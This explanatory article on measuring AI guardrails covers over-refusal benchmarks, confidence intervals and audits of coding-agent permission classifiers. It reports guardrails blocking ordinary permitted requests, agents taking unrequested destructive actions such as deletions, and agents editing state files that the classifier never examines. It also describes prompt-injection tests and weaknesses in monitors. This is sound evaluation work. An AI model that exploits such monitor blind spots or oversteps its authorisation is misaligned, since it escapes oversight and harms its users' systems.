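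Lin and colleagues ran their guardrail, PGuard, and several others on both benchmarks, on WildChat, and on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions for training models. The table gives the percentage of queries blocked by three of the other guardrails and by the two versions of PGuard with the lowest and highest averages on the two benchmarks.

| Guardrail | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
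|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 14.89 | 5.93 | 0.14 | 1.45 |
| WildGuard-7B | 1.07 | 8.64 | 0.62 | 5.47 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 7.65 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 10.32 |
| PGuard, lowest average | 10.06 | 2.18 | 0.24 | 7.43 |
| PGuard, highest average | 14.49 | 17.69 | 0.56 | 9.55 |

The two versions of PGuard blocked 6.1% and 16.1% of the benchmark prompts on average, but only 0.24% and 0.56% of the Alpaca prompts. Across all six versions, the benchmark average was 25 to 51 times the Alpaca rate. Using the benchmark average to predict mistakes on ordinary requests would therefore give far too high an estimate.

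The benchmarks also rank the guardrails differently from the other collections and from each other. GradSafe has the lowest block rates in the table on Alpaca and WildChat and the highest on XSTest. YuFeng-XGuard-8B does best on OR-Bench and worst on WildChat. None of these columns is enough to choose a guardrail, because they don't show how many harmful requests each one misses.

Alpaca and WildChat are both supposed to represent benign traffic, yet each version of PGuard blocked 13 to 31 times as many queries on WildChat. The paper averages the results from the two collections to get interception rates of 3.7% to 5.1%, which describe neither collection and would change a great deal if the two were weighted differently. Only WildChat consists of real traffic, but its labels are also more doubtful.

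Benchmark results are most useful to people whose normal work looks dangerous, such as toxicologists and security engineers, because an overall rate can hide how often a guardrail wrongly blocks them. Cunningham and colleagues compared a separate language model used as a classifier with a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity. They set both to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a dataset of general chatbot traffic. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so a chemist would have had more trouble with it.

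Precision, like the block rate, depends on the mix of prompts used to measure it. On a set of jailbreak prompts (attempts to get a model to break its rules), PGuard combined with a second guardrail had a precision of 98%. Lin and colleagues chose those prompts to make risky answers common, so the same system's precision would almost certainly be much lower on ordinary traffic.

### Expert review of a sample

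The most direct method is to have knowledgeable people review the blocks. Both numbers called the false positive rate can be estimated this way, without reviewing any allowed actions. If reviewers check 100 of guardrail A's 483 blocks and find 83 mistakes, the first rate, the share of blocks that are wrong, is about 83%. That means about 400 of the 483 blocks are mistaken, and dividing 400 by all 100,000 examined actions gives the second rate, 0.4%. Strictly, the divisor should be the harmless actions only, but leaving out the 100 harmful ones barely changes the result.

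The weakness of this method is that experts disagree. In *StepShield*, four annotators with security backgrounds checked every run, and a senior colleague resolved disputes. Their agreement on the exact step at which an agent went wrong was 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is high, but Felicia and colleagues also regenerated any run that failed the review, so the final collection is probably clearer than real logs. A guardrail's mistakes tend to cluster in unclear cases, so leaving those out will make the guardrail look better than it is.

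The MagicSchool figures depend heavily on how the team reviewed the flags. The team used fixed rules to dismiss common types of spurious flag among the original 4,002 and had people judge the rest, whereas people judged all of the later 88. Dismissing a whole group of flags also dismisses any real failures in it, so the 24 real failures found among the original flags may be an undercount. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the two precision figures differently. This may partly explain why the number of real failures rose from 24 to 43 on the same test cases, although the team also made some evaluators stricter.

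The paper is inconsistent about the 20 flags that the revised evaluator for incomplete answers produced. The main results describe all 20 as false positives, but a note to the detailed table of rates counts them among the confirmed failures. If they were real failures, precision after the changes would be 63 out of 88, or 72%, rather than 49%.

Reviewers also need to agree on what "false" means. MagicSchool's analysts wanted flags that would lead to a change in the product, and the team rewrote many of the evaluators' instructions so that debatable violations pass. By that standard, a flag on a real but trivial flaw is a false positive, but a stricter school might call it correct.

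OpenAI had the same difficulty with harmful cases. When its test of planted instructions included deletions and data tampering, Auto-review's recall fell from 99.3% to 90.2%. But Trębacz and colleagues report that most of the missed cases weren't serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed with the approval. Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues (2026), who used 29 labelled cases in their own guardrail test, note more generally in *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* that human labels "may reflect author or annotator assumptions".

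A team can reduce these problems by writing down its definition of a false positive before the review, having two people judge each block separately, and publishing how often they disagreed. Mixing in allowed actions and hiding the guardrail's verdict also helps, since a reviewer who knows an action was blocked may look for reasons to justify the block.

### Why complaints undercount mistakes

Some organisations wait for users to report false positives. This almost always undercounts them, because users report a block only if they notice it, believe it was wrong, and think reporting it is worth the effort.

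Users often don't notice when a guardrail mistakenly denies an agent's action. In OpenAI's snapshot, only three of the seven denials led to a question for the user. If mistaken denials follow the same pattern, users would see fewer than half of them. If, hypothetically, one in ten of the users who saw a mistaken denial reported it, there would be about four complaints for every 100 mistakes. In Anthropic's month of shadow testing, users couldn't see any of the mistakes, so none could have led to a complaint.

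Users who do notice may respond in other ways. Trębacz and colleagues report that people frustrated by approval requests switch to the mode with no enforced limits or write very broad allow rules. They also report that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command that begins with "python". A chatbot user can rephrase the question or go to a competitor. If the most annoyed users leave, complaints may fall while the guardrail gets worse.

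Some complaints also come from people whose request was harmful, so the number of complaints isn't a reliable minimum for the number of false positives. Complaints are still a good source of examples, particularly of serious mistakes, since people are more likely to report a block that wasted hours of their time than one that wasted a minute.

### What a mistake costs

How much harm a false positive does depends mostly on what happens next. In a two-stage system, the first stage's mistakes may do almost none. The probe in Anthropic's newer classifiers sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system as a whole flags 0.05%. More than 99% of the probe's flags therefore only add some computation, and the user gets an answer as usual.

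A refusal to a customer is more serious, because there may be no agent to try another way. These classifiers also check an answer while the model is still writing it, and one flag blocks everything that follows, so a mistaken flag can remove anything from the last few lines to the whole answer. If the customer then leaves, the company may never connect the lost sale with the block.

The same false positive rate can mean a short delay or a long one, because a wrongly blocked agent may quickly find another route or may stop until a user responds. Suppose all seven denials in OpenAI's snapshot were mistakes, and the agent needed an extra minute for each of the four safer routes it found. If the user took a minute to answer each of the other three requests, the total delay was seven minutes. If those three requests came from separate jobs that each waited eight hours overnight, the total was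 just over 24 hours.

At MagicSchool, which blocks nothing, false positives took up analysts' time. After a vendor upgraded the model behind one evaluator, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and the team had to investigate to confirm that the products hadn't changed.

A guardrail's false positive rate can therefore fall while its users lose more time. A change that prevented 100 one-minute retries but stopped five more eight-hour overnight jobs would reduce the number of false positives by 95, yet users would lose about 38 more hours.

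## What small numbers of cases can and cannot show

Auto mode's 17% miss rate is based on only 52 dangerous actions, while its 0.4% false positive rate is based on 10,000 ordinary ones. A different set of 52 dangerous actions would probably have given a different miss rate, and a confidence interval is the usual way to show how much it might have varied.

### A miss rate from 52 actions

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that people often misread it as a 95% probability that the true rate lies in the particular range calculated.

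The textbook interval for an observed share *p* of *n* cases is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It works badly when the sample is small or the share is close to 0% or 100%. If a guardrail missed none of 52 cases, the interval would have no width at all, as if 52 cases had proved that the guardrail never misses. Bowyer and colleagues tested the textbook method on simulated data, where they knew the true rates. With 100 cases per dataset, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

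(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96 for 95%

The extra terms pull the interval towards 50%, most strongly when *n* is small. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a classifier with 88% recall on 30 positive cases. The textbook interval runs from 76.3% to 99.6%, and the Wilson interval from 71.9% to 95.5%.

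For auto mode, a 17% miss rate on 52 dangerous actions means nine misses, since eight would be 15% and ten would be 19%. With *p* = 9/52, the numerator of the formula is 0.210 ± 0.109 and the denominator is 1.074, which gives an interval of about 9% to 30%. The classifier's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere in that range.

Anthropic also reports that the first stage alone missed 6.6% of these actions, before the second stage released some of what the first had flagged. It doesn't explain this figure, which works out to 3.4 of the 52 actions. Three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Leaving out a few actions wouldn't produce it either, because it takes at least 61 to get 6.6% after rounding. Perhaps Anthropic ran the classifier several times on each action and averaged the results. In that case the 17% may also be an average, which would make "9 of 52" only an approximation.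 The interval would still be about as wide, because rerunning the same 52 actions adds no new ones.

The formula also applies only to a random sample of dangerous actions, and these 52 aren't one. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set can't include a dangerous action that nobody noticed. If the actions people overlook are also harder for the classifier to catch, the true miss rate is higher than 17%. The mix of cases can matter far more than sampling error. In an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, the miss rate was 81% (see the next section).

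### Why dangerous cases are the scarcer sample

A false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 actions is about 40 mistaken blocks, with a Wilson interval of 0.29% to 0.54%. This interval is a quarter of a percentage point wide, while the interval for the miss rate is 20 points wide. The difference is smaller in relative terms. The top of the false positive interval is a bit less than twice the bottom, while the top of the miss interval is about three times the bottom. For rare events, relative precision depends mainly on the number of events (here 40 mistaken blocks and 9 misses), and much less on how many cases the team checked.

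Harmless actions are easy to collect because nearly any ordinary traffic will do. A harmful action can be added only after an agent attempts one in a real session and someone notices, saves and labels it. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, it takes about 52,000 actions to find 52 harmful ones. Narrowing the interval around 17% to plus or minus three percentage points would require about 600 harmful actions, or about 600,000 actions in total, even if reviewers recognised every harmful one.

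Better agents propose fewer harmful actions, which leaves even fewer cases for testing a guardrail. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, a 2026 test of a guardrail for agents, ran 288 Claude Code episodes with attacks that the researchers had written. The agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, proposed nothing harmful, even without protection. The guardrail had nothing to stop, so its miss rate would be zero divided by zero. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* acknowledges that these episodes do not measure the guardrail's effectiveness.

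When real dangerous cases are scarce, testers can generate more. Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to send private data outside, and auto mode missed 5.7% of them, with an interval of 4.4% to 7.3%. This interval is much narrower than the one for the 52 real actions, and the two don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference in miss rates. The 5.7% is a fairly precise estimate for generated data theft, but a developer whose agent might misread "clean up the PR" still has only the 52 real cases to go on.

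### When nothing happens

Guardrail tests often find no errors. If a test of *n* independent cases finds none, the 95% upper limit on the true error rate is about 3/*n*. This approximation, called the rule of three, is good when *n* is larger than about 30. It works because the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ when the true error rate is *p*. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a higher error rate would rarely produce a test with no errors.

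*BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) tested a guardrail that sits in front of a web application and blocks requests for data that the user has no right to see. The guardrail blocked none of 1,732 harmless requests. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.17% on the false positive rate. The paper reports 0.22%, which matches the Wilson formula. With zero events, the top of the Wilson interval is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), or roughly 3.84/*n*. The Wilson limit is higher mainly because it comes from a two-sided interval, while the rule of three gives a one-sided limit. Either way, the guardrail probably blocks fewer than about one in 450 harmless requests of this kind.

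The qualifier "of this kind" matters because a script generated the requests. Ndebugre says that a fuller evaluation needs real production traffic, especially for rare but legitimate requests. Small changes to the set-up can also affect the results. In a separate test, the same guardrail made no mistakes on 600 harmless requests when its language model was Claude Haiku or Sonnet, but made three when the model was Claude Opus.

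BACGUARD also blocked all 150 attacks in its main test, for a reported interval of 98% to 100%. The 150 attacks were five scenarios, each repeated 30 times. Fixed rules decide four of the five without a language model, so the guardrail will give the same answer on every run of those four. Ndebugre says that these intervals reflect consistency across repeated runs and "do not measure generalization". If each scenario counts as one observation, the Wilson interval for the share blocked is 57% to 100%.

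### Seventy-two scenarios, ten times each

The same question arises with the best-known test of auto mode. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test coding agents against prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the agent reads. The testers ran 72 scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, ten times each against each model. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts per model succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

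If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be 3/720, or about 0.4%. If the ten runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, there would really be only 72 observations, and the limit would be about 4%. A standard formula covers the cases in between:

effective sample = total attempts ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

*m* is the number of runs per scenario, and *ρ* measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 720 attempts give as much information as about 131 independent ones, and the limit is 2.3%. *ρ* can't be estimated from this test because every run had the same result. Using all three models adds little information, since all three were tested on the same 72 scenarios.

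*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust for this kind of similarity, and describes them as a "sliding scale" between the two extremes. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests how language models reason in games, intervals that allowed for clustering were a median of 4.1 times wider than those that didn't. Width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so about 17 trials there gave as much information as one independent trial.

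Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 shows that successful attacks can be spread across many scenarios or concentrated in one. In tests with 200 attempts per scenario, with extended thinking on and no added safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded in coding and 0.54% in computer use. The coding successes came from 13 of 40 scenarios, while the computer-use successes all came from one of 14. Although the success rates are almost identical, Anthropic would have thirteen weaknesses to look into for coding and one for computer use.

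In that computer-use scenario, about 15 of the 200 attempts succeeded, or 7.5%. At that rate, ten attempts would all fail about 46% of the time, so a test with only ten runs per scenario, like Trajectory Labs', could easily have produced a perfect score.

A count of zero successes is also weak evidence that a guardrail works if there would have been almost none without it. Without auto mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models in the Trajectory Labs test was 0.09%. That presumably represents two successes in 2,160 attempts, 720 on each of three models. If auto mode made no difference and each success was equally likely to fall in the guarded or unguarded runs, both would fall in the unguarded runs a quarter of the time.

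The same test is more informative about Codex. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, which works out to 137 and 42 out of 720. Auto-review did worse than auto mode in absolute terms, but the evidence that it stopped attacks is much stronger. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which might score differently.

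The browser tests in the system card are better evidence that auto mode stops prompt injections. Attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. They succeeded at least once in 71 scenarios against Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards, and in none with auto mode. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the success rate with auto mode is still somewhere between 0.23% and 2.3%, but auto mode clearly accounts for most of the difference. Auto mode in these tests combines probes on incoming content with the classifier on actions, so the result doesn't show how much the classifier contributed.

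### Attacks that were not in the test

A confidence interval covers only the kinds of attack included in the test. The limit of 0.4% or 4% applies to attacks like the 72 that Trajectory Labs used, but real attackers can try other kinds. The testers had also optimised those attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody was adjusting them to get past auto mode. Anthropic warns in the system card that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

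Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, asked for more independent confirmation of the 720-attempt result. He described an attack through a malicious software package and wasn't sure how any version of auto mode could prevent it. If none can, running the 72 scenarios another thousand times would narrow the interval but not reveal this weakness.

He had made a similar point in June about a public challenge in which some 2,000 people emailed an AI assistant to try to make it leak a secret. All 6,000 attempts failed. The rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.05% on the success rate, but the entrants aren't a random sample of future attackers, and many of them probably tried the same few ideas. Willison said the failures offered "no guarantees" against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

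### Rules that fired three times

Small samples are even more common on the dashboards that organisations use to manage guardrails. A typical dashboard lists each rule with its override rate, so a rule that fired three times and was overridden twice appears as 67%. The Wilson interval for two out of three is 21% to 94%, so three firings reveal little about the true rate. Even that interval is too narrow if all three firings came from one developer retrying one command.

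Sorting the dashboard by override rate makes the problem worse, because it tends to put rarely used rules at the top and bottom of the list. Imagine 200 rules, all with a true override rate of 30%. Half of them fired 300 times each and half fired three times each. Nearly all the busy rules will show rates between about 22% and 38%. Among the 100 rarely used rules, around three will show 100%, 19 will show 67%, and 34 will show 0%. All 200 rules are equally good, so a manager who deletes the 20 at the top of the list and praises the people who wrote the 20 at the bottom is responding to chance.

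Pooling corrects this by using the other rules as evidence about each one. Bowyer and colleagues describe a suitable model for groups of test questions, and it carries over to rules. Each rule has its own true rate, and those rates vary around a common average. A number *d* describes how tightly they cluster. If *d* and the average are known, the best estimate for one rule is:

pooled estimate = (overrides + *d* × average) ÷ (firings + *d*)

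In effect, every rule starts with *d* imaginary firings at the average rate. The table uses an average of 30% and *d* = 10.

| Overrides | Raw rate | 95% interval | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 44% to 100% | 46% |
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 21% to 94% | 38% |
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 0% to 56% | 23% |
| 200 of 300 | 67% | 61% to 72% | 65% |

The rule with 200 overrides out of 300 now ranks first, well ahead of the rule with three out of three. In practice, the team has to estimate *d* and the average from the data. If the rules with many cases have very similar rates, *d* is large and the estimates for rules with few cases move very close to the average, but they move less if those rates differ widely.

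Pooling data across rules is reliable only to the extent that the rules are comparable. A rule about deleting production databases and a rule about code formatting probably shouldn't share an average, so it makes sense to pool within groups of similar rules. Pooling also makes a bad rule that rarely fires look closer to average than it is. If a rule has fired only three times, someone can read all three cases, which will usually be more useful than any estimate.

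### Telling 0.4% from 0.8%

Comparing two versions of a guardrail takes more data than measuring one. Suppose a team wants to know whether an update has doubled the false positive rate from 0.4% to 0.8%. The usual formula for the number of harmless items in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so comparing two equally good versions gives a false alarm one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the team detects a real doubling four times in five. The team therefore needs about 5,800 harmless items for each version, which would contain about 23 mistaken blocks before the update and 46 after it. With only 1,000 items for each version, the team would expect four mistaken blocks before and eight after, and would detect the doubling about one time in five.

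These numbers are correct only if the items are independent. If false positives tend to come in pairs from the same session, the team needs about twice as many items. The team can save effort by running both versions on the same items, with one in shadow mode, because then only the items on which the versions disagree affect the comparison. In the best case, where the new version repeats all the old version's mistakes and makes an equal number of new ones, about 2,000 items would be enough.

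To show that a new version has halved the miss rate from 17% to 8.5%, an evaluator needs about 240 harmful actions per version if each version is tested on its own set. That is more than four times as many as Anthropic had, and at a base rate of 0.1%, finding one such set would require searching about 240,000 actions.

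## What block counts leave out: missed actions and refusals the model would have made anyway

Reviewers tend to check blocked actions rather than allowed ones, because blocks are few and already listed, while misses are rare among the allowed actions. They learn how many blocks were mistakes but nothing about the misses, which are all among the actions they didn't read.

Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate cancer screening. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood level of a protein called PSA is above a threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so researchers know little about how many men below it have cancer. If they calculate the test's accuracy only from men who had a biopsy, they overestimate its recall (doctors say "sensitivity"). They also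 overestimate its false positive rate, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains. One review of 112 studies in major medical journals found verification bias in 54% of them, according to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*.

A related bias arises when a company checks blocked and allowed actions in different ways. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or near-normal scans had the standard confirming test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of a blood clot. A company does much the same if its experts read the blocked actions but it counts an allowed action as harmful only when someone reports an incident. If an allowed action causes harm that nobody traces back to the agent, the decision to allow it then counts as correct.

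### An audit of one million actions

Suppose a guardrail examines 1,000,000 actions and blocks 4,000. The security team reviews random samples of both the blocked and the allowed actions.

| | Total | Reviewed | Harmful in the sample | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 4,000 | 400 | 68 | 680 |
| Allowed | 996,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 199 |

The estimated recall is 680 ÷ 879, or 77%. The team must scale up each sample separately because it reviewed one block in ten but only about one allowed action in 200. Without scaling, it would count 68 harmful blocks and one miss, and would report a recall of 99%. It would also report a false positive rate of 6.2% instead of about 0.33%. Both figures would be too high, as the medical literature predicts.

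This scaling is essentially the correction that Begg and Greenes proposed for medical tests. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* applies to this audit, which found only one false negative. If the reviewers had happened to find none, the estimated recall would be 100%, and if they had found two, it would be 63%.

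For one harmful action in a sample of 5,000, the exact 95% interval is about 0.0005% to 0.11%. Among 996,000 allowed actions, that is between 5 and about 1,110 misses, so recall could be anywhere from roughly 38% to 99%. The sample of blocks adds much less uncertainty. Varying only the number of harmful blocks over its interval gives a recall between 73% and 81%.

Reviewers' mistakes can greatly change the estimated recall when misses are this rare. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless action in 1,000 as harmful, they will report about five false misses on top of the real one, and the estimated recall will fall to about 36%. Several people should check each apparent miss before anyone scales it up. If the reviewers overlook the one real miss, nobody will notice, and the estimated recall will be 100%.

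### Reviewing the riskier actions more heavily

The team can learn more from the same 5,000 reviews by focusing on actions that are more likely to be harmful. Suppose 50,000 of the allowed actions deleted something, sent data elsewhere or changed permissions. The team could review 2,500 of these and 2,500 of the other 946,000.

| Allowed actions | Total | Reviewed | Each reviewed action represents | Harmful in the sample | Estimated misses |
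|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier | 50,000 | 2,500 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Others | 946,000 | 2,500 | 378 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated recall is still 77%, but it depends on ten misses instead of one. The interval for the riskier group runs from about 96 to 367 misses, which puts recall between 65% and 88%. The weights in the fourth column make the result valid. If the team left them out and treated the 5,000 reviews as one random sample, the ten harmful actions would scale up to 1,992 misses and recall would appear to be 25%.

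The narrower interval assumes that the other 946,000 actions contain almost no misses, which the sample alone can't establish. By the rule of three, finding no misses in 2,500 reviews is compatible with up to about 1,100 misses in that group, which would lower recall to about 34%. Reducing that limit to 100 misses would take about 28,000 reviews.

The team therefore needs another reason to believe those actions were harmless. Perhaps they all ran in a sandbox that contained nothing valuable. A model could also read every action in the group and pass suspicious ones to people, but the team would then have to measure how much the model overlooks.

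The choice of risk signal also matters. Auto mode's first stage would be quite a good signal. In Anthropic's test, it missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions, while the two stages together missed 17%, so the first stage had flagged about three in five of the eventual misses before the second stage released them. The second stage never examined the other two in five because the first stage had let them through. An auditor who relied only on the guardrail's flags would sample those lightly, so it is better to use a signal that doesn't come from the guardrail, such as the type of command or the system it affects.

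### Actions that the guardrail never examined

The audit covers only actions that the guardrail examined. If some harmful actions skip it, the recall for the whole system is lower:

end-to-end recall = share of harmful actions examined × recall on the examined ones

The independent test of auto mode in April 2026, reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, measured both parts. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called AmPermBench from 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. In each, the user's aim is clear, but the request leaves open which items the agent may touch, how many, or how risky the operation is. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, an article about the test, lists the four tasks as deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and cleaning up build artifacts (files that a build leaves behind). Each task has 32 versions,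 combining four levels of specificity, four of how much the action could affect, and two of risk.

Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the harmful ones, with a 95% interval of 73.8% to 87.4%. Auto mode's classifier never examined 36.8% of the actions, because edits to files in the project folder skip it. Among the 160 actions it examined, the miss rate was 70.3% and the false positive rate was 31.9%.

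Machine Heart gives the overall counts, and together with these percentages they determine the whole table:

| | Blocked | Examined and allowed | Never examined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 27 | 64 | 51 | 142 |
| Harmless | 22 | 47 | 42 | 111 |
| Total | 49 | 111 | 93 | 253 |

The article describes all 93 unexamined actions as misses, but by its counts, at most 51 of them could be. The classifier examined 64% of the harmful actions and blocked 30% of those, for an end-to-end recall of 19%. With this coverage, even a perfect classifier would have stopped only 64% of the harmful actions.

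The classifier blocked 49 of the 160 actions it examined, or 31%. It blocked 30% of the harmful actions and 32% of the harmless ones, so on this benchmark as a whole, blocking was almost unrelated to whether an action was harmful. Someone who saw only the overall block rate would miss this and might think the guardrail was very strict, perhaps too strict.

The results vary a lot by task. The consultancy OwnYourAI gives the counts in its summary of *Measuring the Permission Gate*. When cancelling jobs, auto mode blocked 15 of 32 harmful actions and only 6 of 57 harmless ones, so it distinguished them fairly well. When restarting services, it blocked 1 of 4 harmful actions and 13 of 40 harmless ones. Artifact cleanup accounts for 84 of the 142 harmful actions, and auto mode missed 78 of those 84. Excluding that task, it missed 64% of harmful actions.

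Label errors may also have made the classifier look worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones than it was. A model labeled actions as harmful or harmless, and OwnYourAI reports that the model's labels matched human annotators' labels in 88% of sampled cases. Random labeling errors pull the measured block rates for harmful and harmless actions closer together.

Auto mode performed especially badly on artifact cleanup because the expected command-line tool was sometimes unavailable. In those cases, the agent edited the files that recorded the system's state, and auto mode doesn't examine such edits. Ji and colleagues conclude that auto mode relies on dangerous actions going through the shell, while agents can often achieve the same effect by editing files.

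How much this matters outside the benchmark depends on what is in the project folder. Version control is a good safeguard for ordinary source code but a weaker one for a configuration file that another program reads and acts on immediately. Codex leaves an even larger share of actions unreviewed because they stay inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model could still do harm there "in ways Auto-review never sees".

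### Does 81% contradict 17%?

Anthropic reported a miss rate of 17%. Ji and colleagues write that the gap reflects "a fundamentally different workload rather than a contradiction", since they wrote their requests to test the boundary of what the user had authorised. That surely explains part of the gap, but Anthropic's figure also describes the classifier alone, so 70.3% is a fairer comparison than 81.0%.

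The two tests seem to have exposed the same weakness. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger, such as a deletion, but wrongly treated something the user said earlier as permission. The extent of the permission is unclear in every AmPermBench request, so a classifier with this weakness would probably do much worse there.

The important question for a user is how often real requests are like the ones in the benchmark. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a later benchmark of the same kind, calls underspecified instructions "common in operational settings", though it offers test results rather than a count from real use. A team that writes precise requests might see something close to Anthropic's figure, while a team that types "clean up the old jobs" into a shared cluster might see something much worse. (Anthropic's 17% also comes from only 52 actions,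 and from an earlier version of the classifier.)

Even an action that the classifier examines may show no sign of the harm it will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a standard clean-up command that deletes only temporary files in one project but the source code in another, because each project defines the command differently. They created 102 tasks in which a tool damages a file that the request never mentioned, and paired each with a "safe twin" that has the same request and command but a harmless tool.

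Auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the matching harmless command in 3.9% of the twins. Wu and colleagues ran it with models from other companies as both agent and classifier, so these aren't the rates Claude Code users would see. But any classifier that reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls would have the same difficulty telling the harmful commands from the harmless ones. A coverage figure would count all these commands as examined, even though the guardrail had no access to the evidence needed to judge them.

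### What the flagged sessions show

Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval appears to avoid these problems, because it measures harm in real sessions instead of counting blocks. From May to June 2026, Anthropic re-graded sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested and that scored at least 7 out of 10 for severity appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Deleting rows from a production database would score 7. Anthropic says auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level it tested.

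Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. With the published percentages, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would involve serious harm, so auto mode would have the worse record. The same is true whenever auto mode sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual ones.

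Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the flagging rates differ that much. Auto mode lets the agent work longer without interruption, which gives the safety systems more actions to flag. They might also flag a session because the agent attempted something that auto mode then blocked. That session would add to the denominator without adding a completed harm, which would lower the 2.4%. If the systems flagged both kinds of session equally often, the published ratio would be a fair estimate of the real one, at least for the kinds of harm they can detect. Both figures omit harm in unflagged sessions, which is another example of verification bias.

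Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode did not become the default until August. People who switched it on early may have been more experienced and written clearer requests, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. They may also have given the agent longer and riskier jobs, which would make it look less safe. The comparison also can't isolate the classifier's effect, because auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules. Some of the harm in the "manual" sessions may have come from commands that such a rule allowed without a prompt.

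All the sessions came from accounts that had opted in to letting Anthropic use their data, so the percentages may not apply to companies that don't share data. This would bias the comparison between the modes only if opting in affected the users of each mode differently.

The grader was a model, and Anthropic doesn't say whether its input revealed which mode a session had used. If the input showed that a user had approved a command, the grader might have classified the harm as requested by the user, which would make manual approval look better than it was. Random grading errors would also tend to hide a real difference. For example, if the grader wrongly found serious harm in 1% of sessions in both groups, the true figures would be about 5.3% and 1.4%, and their ratio would be larger than the published one.

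Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions either, so readers can't tell whether the difference is due to chance. It easily could be with 100 sessions in each group (about six against two), but that would be unlikely with 1,000 (63 against 24).

A stronger study would assign the mode at random and grade a random sample of all sessions, flagged or not. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, which a later section covers, avoids the problem of users choosing their own mode, but it measures reactions to a planted command, not harm in ordinary work. Anthropic could also compare all sessions on the affected plans before and after the default changed in August, whichever mode each user ended up in. It could use the enterprise plans that kept the old default to account for other changes over the same weeks. The flagged-session comparison is some evidence in auto mode's favour, but it doesn't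 establish that auto mode more than halves serious harm.

### Who made the refusal?

A guardrail can also block a harmful request without preventing any harm, if the model behind it would have refused anyway. Tests of chatbots often credit the guardrail with all of the system's refusals. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, worked out how many were due to the guardrail.

Their counting method is simple. When the guardrail blocks a request, the system returns a fixed message and the model never receives the request. Any response that exactly matches the fixed message is therefore a guardrail block, and no request can count as both a block and a model refusal. A separate model reads the remaining responses and counts the refusals among them. The guardrail's share is then:

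guardrail's share = guardrail blocks ÷ (guardrail blocks + model refusals)

The calculation needs only the stored responses, so anyone who has already run such a test can do it afterwards.

The researchers applied this to one guardrail in front of two models, with 100 harmful requests for each combination of model and request format. They kept the guardrail and the models the same and varied only what the guardrail could read:

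- When the harmful content was in a part of the message that the guardrail doesn't read, it blocked nothing and its share was 0%.
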